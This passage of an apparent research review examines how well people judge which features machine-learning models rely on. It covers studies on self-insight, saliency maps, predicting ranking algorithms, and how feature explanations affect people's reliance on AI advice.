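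The fitted formula can also be of the wrong kind. For example, someone who rejects every flat on a busy road and then takes the largest of the rest isn't adding up weighted features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-insight by assuming that everyone weighs every feature. In their own experiments, only 40% of participants did, while the others used shortcuts, such as going by a single feature.

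Morris and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used particular shortcuts. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 in one on films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring their preferences from those choices.

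Farber (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about food. His 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% had the same leading attributes in their ranking as in their choices. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in those estimates.

Choosing a home is a matter of preference. The task in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) is closer to prediction because answers could be wrong. Participants learned from experience to predict an outcome from four clues, and could then report accurately how useful the clues were and how they had used them. People who predict rents or illnesses have more than four features to consider and already hold beliefs about them.

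An importance rating therefore contains information about how a person judges, especially when there are few features and she has just made many similar judgments. When her rating doesn't match her judgments, the researcher has to rule out problems with the question, the range of cases and the formula before concluding that she lacks insight.

### Ratings of what ought to count

People may also answer a question about importance by saying what should matter. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked people about features that a US court tool used to predict reoffending, such as a defendant's own criminal record and the records of family and friends. In judging whether it was fair to use a feature, people considered its relevance, but also whether defendants had any choice about it, whether it invaded their privacy, and whether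 using it could worsen existing disadvantages.

Suppose a woman believes that defendants whose brothers have been in prison reoffend more often, but thinks it wrong to hold this against them. If a researcher asks how important the brother's record is, she may answer 1 out of 5. A researcher who compares this answer with the model's heavy use of family records would conclude that she misunderstands the model, even though her answer was about what is fair and not about the model.

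*Who Gets What, According to Whom* (2021) compared how important people said attributes were with how much weight they gave them when judging who should receive a service. Participants judged descriptions of people that varied in several attributes, then rated how important each attribute had been to them. Democrats and Republicans agreed on which attributes not to use. They agreed less on how to rank the attributes they did use, and the Republicans' ranking also depended on whether the researchers based it on ratings or judgments. People may find it easier to say which attributes they ruled out than to rank the rest.

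Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by asking separate questions, such as "How much does this feature help predict reoffending?", "How much do you think the program uses it?" and "Should the program use it?"

### Comparing people and image classifiers

The largest comparisons of human and model feature importance use photographs. The features are the image's pixels, so people mark important regions instead of rating a list of features.

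*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, a player sees a photograph and marks the parts that matter most for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and a neural network in ClickMe. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicks on it. ClickMe covers 196,499 images and Clicktionary only 200, but the Clicktionary data are more reliable.

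The researchers made corresponding maps for 84 neural networks by calculating how much a small change in each pixel affected the network's output. They measured the rank correlation between the human map and the network's map of each image. Maps from two groups of people had an average correlation of only 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by 0.66. A score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

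The network that agreed most with people scored 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than this one, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of images correctly and scored 22% for agreement, the same as a network that classified only 63% correctly. People concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, and marked less of the background than the networks used.

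Half of the networks did no better than a single map used for every photograph. The researchers made this map by averaging people's clicks over all the images, and it mostly highlights the centre, where photographers tend to put the object. Some of the agreement between people and networks may therefore just reflect where objects usually are.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same rise and fall in a larger set of networks. The network that agreed best with people accounted for about half of the variation in their maps. Its developers had trained it to withstand small changes designed to fool it. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which used clues such as background textures, labels and watermarks. (The researchers calculated agreement differently from Fel and colleagues, so the half and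 the 38% aren't comparable.)

A watermark can help a network classify images in one collection, because photographs of a certain object often come from the same agency there, but it can be useless in other collections. Other clues that people overlook may be useful everywhere. Researchers can't tell which kind of clue a network uses from its accuracy on the original collection, as with the program that sorted religious posts in *Why Should I Trust You?*

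Networks can be accurate without ignoring the regions people consider important. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to classify images while keeping their maps of important regions close to people's. These networks' maps matched people's more closely than the ordinary versions' maps did, and the networks were also more accurate.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which uses ClickMe to evaluate newer networks, describes it as a direct measure of the visual evidence that people rely on. Strictly speaking, the human maps show what players think they use. But Linsley and colleagues note that the marked regions help people recognise objects significantly more than regions that merely stand out, so players' beliefs seem to be largely right about human vision. Those beliefs would mislead a player who assumed that a classifier uses the same features.

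The results concern networks built to classify images, which may differ from the language models that people now ask about their photographs.

### Comparing people and models on text and tables

For text, researchers ask people to highlight words. Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, had online workers judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative and mark the words behind their judgment. They compared the marked words with neural networks' attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the review. The weights matched people's choices more closely in a network that read the reviews in both directions than in one that read them only forwards. But a large attention weight doesn't prove that changing the word would change the network's answer, so attention weights are a weaker measure of a word's importance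 to the model than the effect of shuffling or removing it.

People and a good model unsurprisingly agree on a review, since words such as "delicious" and "awful" are obvious clues. But people wanted to delete many of the words that the program for sorting religious posts relied on most. Agreement therefore depends on the model as well as on the people. Those who assume that a model uses sensible words will be most wrong about models that don't, which are the ones they most need to doubt.

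There seems to be much less evidence for tables of named features, although rent websites, credit scores and most medical risk scores use them. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, measures how well people think they understand a feature, not how much they think it matters, although its subtitle mentions "Assessing Tabular Feature Importance". It has an eight-item questionnaire for numerical features and a nine-item one for categories. The items cover whether a person understands the feature, how it is measured and what it has to do with the outcome. Someone could understand a feature perfectly and still know that it is irrelevant to the prediction, such as the colour of a flat's front door when predicting rent.

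Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used the scale to choose features for two prediction tasks, whether a phone customer will leave and whether a patient smokes. They recruited respondents through personal networks and kept 54 usable responses, so each feature had only about 13 ratings. For each task they took the ten features that were most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. They compared models built this way with models that used the five most useful features:

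| Task and type of model | Accuracy with the five most useful features | Accuracy with the five best understood of the top ten | Features in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2 |
| Leaving, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 3 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2 |

Choosing familiar features reduced accuracy only slightly. The two sets overlap no more than chance would produce, although Rossberg and colleagues describe the overlap as a remarkable correlation between importance and understandability. The five most useful features are all among the top ten, so five features picked at random from those ten would include 2.5 of them on average, and the actual average is 2.25. These results give no reason to think that people understand the most important features better than the rest of the top ten.

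The ratings also show that a questionnaire can easily measure something unintended. In the smoking data, the feature people said they understood least was hearing in the left ear. The researchers suspect that respondents were unfamiliar with the scale used to record it. Someone may know what poor hearing is without knowing what a hearing score of 2 means.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared ratings of importance with model explanations, but the raters were three professional fraud analysts. The analysts rated features of online purchases from 0 to 4 for each possible reason to suspect or clear a purchase. The researchers then looked up the ratings of the six features, out of 112, that an explanation method identified as most influential in the model's prediction. The average rating was 2.21, 2.15 or 2.05 for reasons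 to suspect fraud, depending on the method, and between 1.22 and 1.28 for reasons to clear a purchase. In interviews, the analysts explained that all features matter about equally when nothing is wrong.

Martin and colleagues don't report how the analysts would have rated six random features, so the average of about 2 out of 4 is hard to judge. The explanation method made only a small difference.

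The closest result for laypeople comes from Hanselle and colleagues, who compared people's COVID-19 rankings with an algorithm's, but those participants were ranking signs of a disease, not guessing what an algorithm would use. A direct test would ask laypeople which features they think a particular model relies on and compare their answers with more than one measure of feature importance for that model.

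### Predicting how an algorithm will rank two posts

Another way to find out what people know about a model is to ask them what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this with 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking posts in a social media feed, using about 50 people for each algorithm. Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

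- It is available, meaning that its concept comes readily to mind in that setting.
- It is compact, meaning that people can think of it as one idea.
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the idea as the person would.

According to this theory, the program's complexity doesn't matter. A language model that sorts posts by whether they are about food is extremely complex, but anyone who has noticed what it does can predict its choices. Few people would think of a program that counts commas, even though it is very simple.

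The researchers decided in advance which conditions each algorithm met. Five met all three, and the others failed at least one:

| How the algorithm ranks posts | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
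| Most likes, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sum of grammatical features, with some posts swapped at random | No | No | No |

Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, six that the algorithm had ranked very high and six that it had ranked very low. They could add more posts, and had to spend at least a minute on the page. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and said which one the algorithm would rank higher. They saw the right answers to ten practice questions, but not to the 30 test questions that followed. Each correct answer beyond the 15 they could expect from guessing earned them $0.10.

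People correctly predicted 85% of the choices made by algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of those made by the others. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met the conditions and at most 61.6% for every algorithm that didn't. Ranking by likes was significantly easier to predict than any of the other four algorithms that met the conditions.

Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that strongly or completely matched the real rule. Of those, 125 had an algorithm that met all three conditions, which is about half of the roughly 250 people who had such an algorithm. Accuracy was 97.5% for people whose description matched completely, 90% for those with a strong match, and 55% for those who were entirely wrong about the rule.

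When the algorithm did not use engagement, such as likes, views or retweets, 44% of people still thought that it did. Another common wrong guess was the time of posting. When practice questions contradicted their first idea, more than 50 people added features to it without saying how the algorithm combined them. One person thought that the algorithm used views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such an explanation is hard to disprove because it could fit almost any result, but it gives little help in predicting the next one.

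### Whether the three conditions are necessary and sufficient

Part of the theory is true by definition. An algorithm is aligned if a person who applies the same idea gets the same result, so someone who has recognised the idea behind an aligned algorithm will almost certainly predict its results correctly. Popowski and colleagues say that the conditions lead to accurate prediction "by construction". The experiment could still test whether people recognise the idea from a short look at a feed.

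Low accuracy on unaligned algorithms is also partly unavoidable. Suppose random swaps leave the post with more likes on top in only 70 of 100 pairs. Someone who knows that the algorithm ranks by likes with random exceptions still can't expect to get more than 70% right. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how well people understand that algorithm.

People can predict an algorithm well from the wrong feature, so the evidence that every condition is necessary is weaker than the gap between 85% and 54% suggests. One participant was right 87% of the time by putting the post with fewer words on top, although the algorithm she was predicting used likes, retweets and views. Two others predicted the pronoun algorithm almost perfectly by ranking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Overall, 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time with little or no idea of the real rule.

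The same thing had happened on a larger scale in an earlier run of the experiment, which the researchers describe in an appendix. They had classified one algorithm, which ranked posts by likes divided by views, as available and aligned but not compact. The theory therefore implied that people wouldn't be able to predict it, but they did significantly better than guessing. A follow-up experiment showed that many had used other features that happened to correlate with the ratio, and their accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those correlations. The researchers then removed this algorithm from the final experiment, partly because of the correlations and partly because a ratio of two features is a borderline case of compactness.

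They preregistered the final experiment, so its main result is sound for the algorithms it included. But they chose those algorithms after seeing a counterexample, and they deliberately chose clear cases. They concede that some are contrived. For example, one ranks posts with more than the median number of likes by good writing and all other posts by bad writing. The large gap in accuracy might shrink with algorithms that are moderately familiar or combine two or three related ideas, as many real ones do.

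No single condition had a significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that any one condition is useless. For example, they are compatible both with alignment alone having no effect and with it multiplying the odds of a correct prediction by about 2.5.

Meeting all three conditions was enough for fairly good predictions in this task, but the task was easy in one respect because each pair consisted of a post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. People would presumably do worse on two posts with similar writing quality. Some of the success here was also due to coincidence, as before. Few people fully described the writing-quality algorithm, but someone who always put the less toxic post on top would have been right in 85% of pairs.

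The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that people who see just an algorithm's results predict it much better when it consistently follows a single familiar idea, however complicated the program is. They may also predict an unfamiliar algorithm well if its features correlate with ones they have noticed.

Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a person knows which features a model uses. In the imaginary town where every flat has 25 square metres per room, an owner who believes that a website counts rooms will predict its figures perfectly even if the website uses only floor area. Her mistake shows when a developer builds a one-room loft of 100 square metres. She doesn't need to know the real feature until then, but after such a change, knowing it would help her decide whether to trust the website.

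Popowski and colleagues also note that predicting an algorithm's errors may require different knowledge from predicting its usual behaviour. A person can know that a program removes inappropriate posts without knowing which harmless posts it will remove by mistake.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

When people don't know how an AI works, they can form expectations about its errors from what they know about other people. Someone who can solve an equation can usually add two numbers, so a person who fails at the addition is unlikely to solve the equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI. In laboratory experiments, people expected tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, and they drew too strong a conclusion when it failed an easy task or succeeded at a hard one.

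An invented example shows how this leads to both under-reliance and over-reliance. In it, human tutors who get a certain easy question wrong solve 30% of hard problems, and those who get it right solve 70%. A chatbot solves 80% of the hard problems, and its occasional mistakes on easy questions are unrelated to how it does on hard ones. A student who sees it get the easy question wrong judges it as she would a tutor, expects it to solve only 30% of hard problems, and stops asking it about them, which is likely to produce under-reliance. Another student sees it solve a hard problem, decides she needn't check its answers to easy questions, and over-relies on it by accepting its mistakes.

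Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences more broadly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Across 79 kinds of task, they collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing whether another was answered correctly. People's inferences were consistent enough for a program to predict them. They then calculated what would happen if people used language models only where they expected a right answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its correct answers made people confident about other questions that it then got wrong. People had less reason to be confident in the weaker model.

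Dreyfuss and Raux also found a related effect outside the laboratory, with an AI that gives advice to parents. Some of its unhelpful answers were closer than others to what a person might have said, though all were equally uninformative. Parents trusted and used the AI less after the answers that seemed less human.

These experiments used language models that are now well out of date. Newer models probably get fewer easy questions wrong, which would give users fewer reasons to dismiss them. They also solve far more problems that people find extremely hard, so users who judge a model as they would a person may be less likely to check its answers to easy questions.

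## How seeing a model's features changes reliance

Many programs display the features behind a prediction in the hope that people will use them to decide whether to follow it. For example, a website that estimates rents might list how much the floor area, the number of rooms and a new kitchen each added to its estimate. An owner can compare this list with what she knows about rents, then accept the estimate if the reasons are good or reject it if, say, most of it comes from the colour of the front door.

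This plan works only if:

- the list describes what the model really did
- she reads it and compares it with the facts about the flat
- her own beliefs about rents are correct
- she acts on what she finds
- bad reasons usually go together with wrong predictions.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A model can be right for a bad reason or wrong despite using sensible features.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

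In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program learned to identify wolves by the snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

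At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the parts of each photograph that had most influenced the prediction, only 3 students trusted the program and 25 mentioned snow.

The students clearly recognised a bad reason, but the flaw was extreme, and laypeople might not know why relying on snow is a problem. The experiment also measured trust in the program as a whole, not whether students could identify its mistakes. The explanations would have helped less with identifying mistakes, because the program also relied on the background when it was right.

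*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested whether similar explanations help with individual predictions. Participants estimated people's ages from photographs with the help of a good model's predictions. Some also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Others saw a random map, or one from a flawed model that often highlighted the background as well as the face. None of the maps significantly changed participants' accuracy or their trust in the predictions. Every group got its predictions from the good model, so ignoring a faulty map did no harm. But participants couldn't have known that, and anyone who checked the model's reasons should have become suspicious.

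### A visible formula for flat prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how laypeople use a model when they can see some or all of how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants all saw the same eight facts about each New York flat and estimated its selling price with a model's help. The model used either all eight facts or only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and participants saw either its full formula or just which features it used. The researchers designed the two models to make the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

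In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, and the average error of these guesses differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But on ordinary flats, they didn't follow the model significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. The accuracy of people's own price estimates differed by at most about $16,000 between groups, or 1% of the average price. On ordinary flats, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

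The researchers also included small flats with too many bathrooms for their size, which the model overpriced because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. It priced one invented flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres), at $1.5 million. People who could see the formula had the information to spot the error, yet their estimates were closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see it. Those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. Seeing the formula also made people's estimates less accurate for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

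A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. But in a third, where participants estimated the prices of all the flats before they saw the model, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the flat's odd layout, which they would have been more likely to notice if they had already studied the flat on their own. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who couldn't see the formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

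The fourth experiment left out the guessing step. People who saw the formula still corrected the mistakes less, so sticking to a guess can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when a red message warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This message contained no information about the model, but it drew people's attention to the fact they needed.

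The experiments were short and tested only one kind of mistake, and the invented flats had no true price. They still show that a person can understand a model well enough to predict its output and yet fail to notice an obvious error.

### A chart that contradicts the CV

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, made the errors in an explanation easier to check. They asked 218 people to rate how suitable six applicants were for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate according to earlier ratings by six psychology graduate students, and three were 40% too low.

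Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts had raised or lowered each score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one applicant's chart had a strongly negative bar for her final grade and a negative bar for her English skills, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants distinguished somewhat between wrong and accurate scores. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

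The effect was small, as having a chart accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the wrong scores. The researchers had expected the opposite and found the effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The charts were supposed to make wrong scores seem more surprising, but the researchers found no sign that they did. People with charts did feel they understood the algorithm better, giving an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for people without them.

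### Thinking aloud about feature weights

For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI's explanations. Most had experience with machine learning, so they were probably better prepared than laypeople to read the explanations. Half used facts such as age and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

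Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI that was right in ten of them. For eight cases they saw LIME weights, displayed as bars or coloured words. For the other eight they saw the two most similar people in the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The table combines the published counts for both tasks:

| First answer and AI's prediction | Final answer right, with feature weights | Final answer right, with similar cases |
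|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Both wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Person wrong, AI right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Both right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| All cases | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71%) |

When people saw feature weights, they were exactly as accurate as the AI alone. When they saw similar cases instead, they were more accurate than the AI, mainly because they followed its wrong advice less often. The one advantage of feature weights was that people switched to correct advice somewhat more often.

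When the AI was wrong, people working alone were right in 40% of cases, but in only 21% once they saw its prediction with feature weights. The weights may not have caused this drop, because nobody saw the predictions without an explanation. Comparing feature weights with similar cases is fairer, but 26 people are too few to settle which is better. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature weights worked better than examples.

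The participants' comments help explain why, in 18 cases, people shown feature weights gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In eight cases they admitted that they had little idea of the answer, and in six they found the explanation sensible. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

People also rejected six correct predictions that matched their own first answers, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of one feature. Some participants complained that the display interfered with their own judgment. One said the coloured words led them to scan the highlights instead of reading the biography.

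### Following right advice more often

An explanation that makes people follow an AI more often can still improve their decisions by reducing under-reliance, the tendency to reject correct advice. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave some participants explanations in ordinary sentences. Participants followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

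The AI was right in 75% of trials, so the explanations added about 3.5 correct answers per 100 trials by making people follow correct advice more often. They also removed about 0.6 by making people follow wrong advice more often, for a net gain of about 3. If the AI had been right only half of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have produced a net gain of about 1.

The researchers warn that this result doesn't show explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an explanation makes people more likely to follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, their answers to yes-or-no questions will still improve whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Anything else that persuades people to follow the AI, such as a convincing advertisement, would have the same effect.

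Explanations don't always have even this benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they could have done much better by following it. The explanations did make participants more confident in their answers.

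### Sensible reasons for an unfair model

People seem to treat reasons they agree with as a sign that a prediction is right, so they can be misled by the choice of which reasons to display. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showing that explanations can lead people to trust a biased or faulty program by hiding its problems.

Such an explanation can fit the program's decisions closely. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group, most of whom live in three districts of a city. An explanation that the model uses the applicant's district would account for nearly all of its decisions without mentioning ethnicity. A customer who thinks it reasonable to use the district would see no reason to object. When features are correlated, as floor area and the number of rooms are, the same predictions can be described in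 more than one way.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that accurate information can mislead people too. Their model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

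The 83 participants saw eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. One group saw only the candidate's details, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but the researchers deliberately left out the importance of each feature, which would have exposed the model.

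Participants who saw the most information agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust than those who saw the least, with average scores of 25.3 and 16.8. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in the other groups. Only three people came close to working out what the model used, and nobody worked it out fully.

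Listing a candidate's grades and class rank probably suggested that the model used them. A display like this can therefore mislead people about model importance without stating anything false. The experiment doesn't show that a true list of feature weights would mislead people. A list with race and gender at the top might well have exposed this model's flaw, as the highlighted snow exposed the wolf classifier's.

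### When the explanation changes people's beliefs

People can check a model better using beliefs they didn't get from it. Bauer and colleagues tested whether seeing feature weights changes those beliefs. They asked 607 laypeople to decide whether to invest money with strangers who might not pay it back. Participants saw ten facts about each stranger, including scores for patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and then the original ten again without the AI. Half also saw each prediction's feature weights, computed with LIME.

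The researchers used participants' decisions to infer how much weight they gave each trait. In the LIME weights, competitiveness counted strongly against repayment and patience counted in favor of it. Participants who saw these weights relied much more on both traits. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which had mattered most to them at first but hardly affected the AI's predictions. They also gave 27% less weight to the prediction itself, so seeing the reasons seems to have led them to judge the traits for themselves.

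Some of these changes lasted after the AI was gone. In the final ten decisions, people who had seen the feature weights significantly changed how they weighed the traits, but people who had seen only predictions did not. In a second study, 153 property professionals estimated the listing prices of German flats. From both studies, the researchers concluded that people readily accept explanations that confirm their beliefs but tend to discount those that contradict them, so misconceptions can persist and even grow.

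Suppose an owner wrongly believes that a new kitchen adds a lot to the rent. A website's explanations sometimes give the kitchen a large weight and sometimes a small one. If she remembers mainly the large ones, she becomes more certain of her mistake. She will then find the website more convincing when it overprices a flat because of its kitchen. Her agreement with the website is no longer independent evidence, since some of her confidence came from its earlier explanations.

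The effects on beliefs about people could be more serious. In an earlier version of their paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) reported that the explanations also made participants more reluctant to invest with men. The published version doesn't draw conclusions about gender, because the two groups of participants may already have differed in how they treated it before they saw the AI.

Learning from a model can also be useful. In two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), professionals made predictions in their own field and could hand over any case to an AI. Those given an explanation of how the AI generally makes predictions judged their own ability better. They also handed over more cases and made better choices about which ones.

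This happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. They doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI, whereas the owner who rejects a rent because the model's reasons are bad doubts the model. Doubting oneself is sensible if the AI predicts better, as it often does. An earlier version, *Knowing (not) to know*, warns that this self-doubt may also lower the confidence of people who are doing well.

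The results show that knowing how an AI works can help people choose between its judgment and their own. They don't show that feature weights help laypeople find individual mistakes, because the participants were professionals who learned about the AI's general logic instead of reading a separate explanation for each case.

### Who chose the features

People might also find a model more believable if they know a human expert chose its features. Participants in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* preferred features that an expert and an algorithm selected together. The researchers, Kornowicz and Thommes, also tested whether this preference affected how much people relied on the model. Their 216 participants judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether football teams had won their home matches. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice if it differed from their answer,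 and could then switch.

Participants were told that an expert, an algorithm or both had chosen the model's six features, but the features and the advice were the same in every group. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 45% of the time. Neither the selection method nor being able to choose it had a significant effect, though the estimates are imprecise. Telling participants that an expert rather than an algorithm had chosen the features could have lowered the odds of switching by about 14% or raised them by as much as 87%.

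The prediction topic had a much clearer effect, with people relying on the AI more where its advice was less useful. They switched to the AI's answer in 54% of disagreements about patients and 38% of those about football, but the AI was right in 53% of the disagreements about patients and 69% of those about football. Overall, people gave the right answer in 47% of disagreements and would have been right in 62% if they had always switched.

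Other evidence also suggests that telling people about human involvement doesn't necessarily change what they do. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants who were told that the price predictions came from a human expert followed them no more closely than others followed the model. Kornowicz and Thommes cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they could choose how the developers trained it, but not if they could change its inputs.

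These experiments tested what people believe about a model's origins, so they don't show whether people would rely more on a model whose features actually look more sensible to them. More reliance might not be an improvement either, since choosing features by human judgment doesn't reliably make a model more accurate.

### When a plausible list is evidence

A list of sensible features is evidence that a prediction is right only if right predictions come with sensible lists more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Its list looks plausible for a share *p* of the right predictions and a share *q* of the wrong ones. When the list looks plausible, the chance that the prediction is right is

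*a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*)

If *p* and *q* are equal, this equals *a*, and the person learns nothing from the list. The table gives three invented examples for an AI that is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The last column shows how many right answers a person would get by rejecting every prediction with an implausible list.

| Plausible among right predictions | Plausible among wrong predictions | Chance AI is right if list is plausible | Chance AI is right if list is implausible | Right answers |
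|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 74 |
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% | 86 |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 89% | 52 |

The second row is the only one where she does better than she would by always following the AI. The third row could describe a model that uses helpful clues people don't expect, like the link between summer air conditioning and winter electricity use in Burlington. A person who rejects predictions because such clues seem strange will reject many of the model's best ones.

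Even an informative list may not justify rejecting a prediction. If the AI in the second row were right in 95 of 100 cases, 73% of its predictions with implausible lists would still be right. The owner of a flat who sees such a list should check the figure more carefully if she can, and otherwise accept it.

The flat-price experiments show how *p* and *q* can be nearly equal. Floor area and the number of bathrooms are sensible features for pricing a flat, and the two-feature model used them every time, whether its price was right or wrong. The problem was the amount it added for a third bathroom in a tiny flat. People could have found this only by comparing the formula with the layout, because the feature names were the same for every prediction. A fixed list of features can help people decide whether to use a model at all, but it can help them spot individual mistakes only if they know something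 about the case that the model handles badly or leaves out.

Chen and colleagues' published counts show that feature weights can contain useful information that people overlook. The weights for and against the prediction nearly balanced, which suggests a close call, in 41 of the AI's 78 wrong predictions but only 23 of its 130 right ones. In the income task, rejecting every such prediction and accepting the rest would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 61% for participants. The researchers defined "nearly balanced" using the same cases, so the 69% figure may be slightly too high.

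But participants rarely mentioned how balanced the weights were and don't seem to have used that information. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 6 of the 14 cases where the weights were nearly balanced and in 7 of the 17 cases where they weren't.

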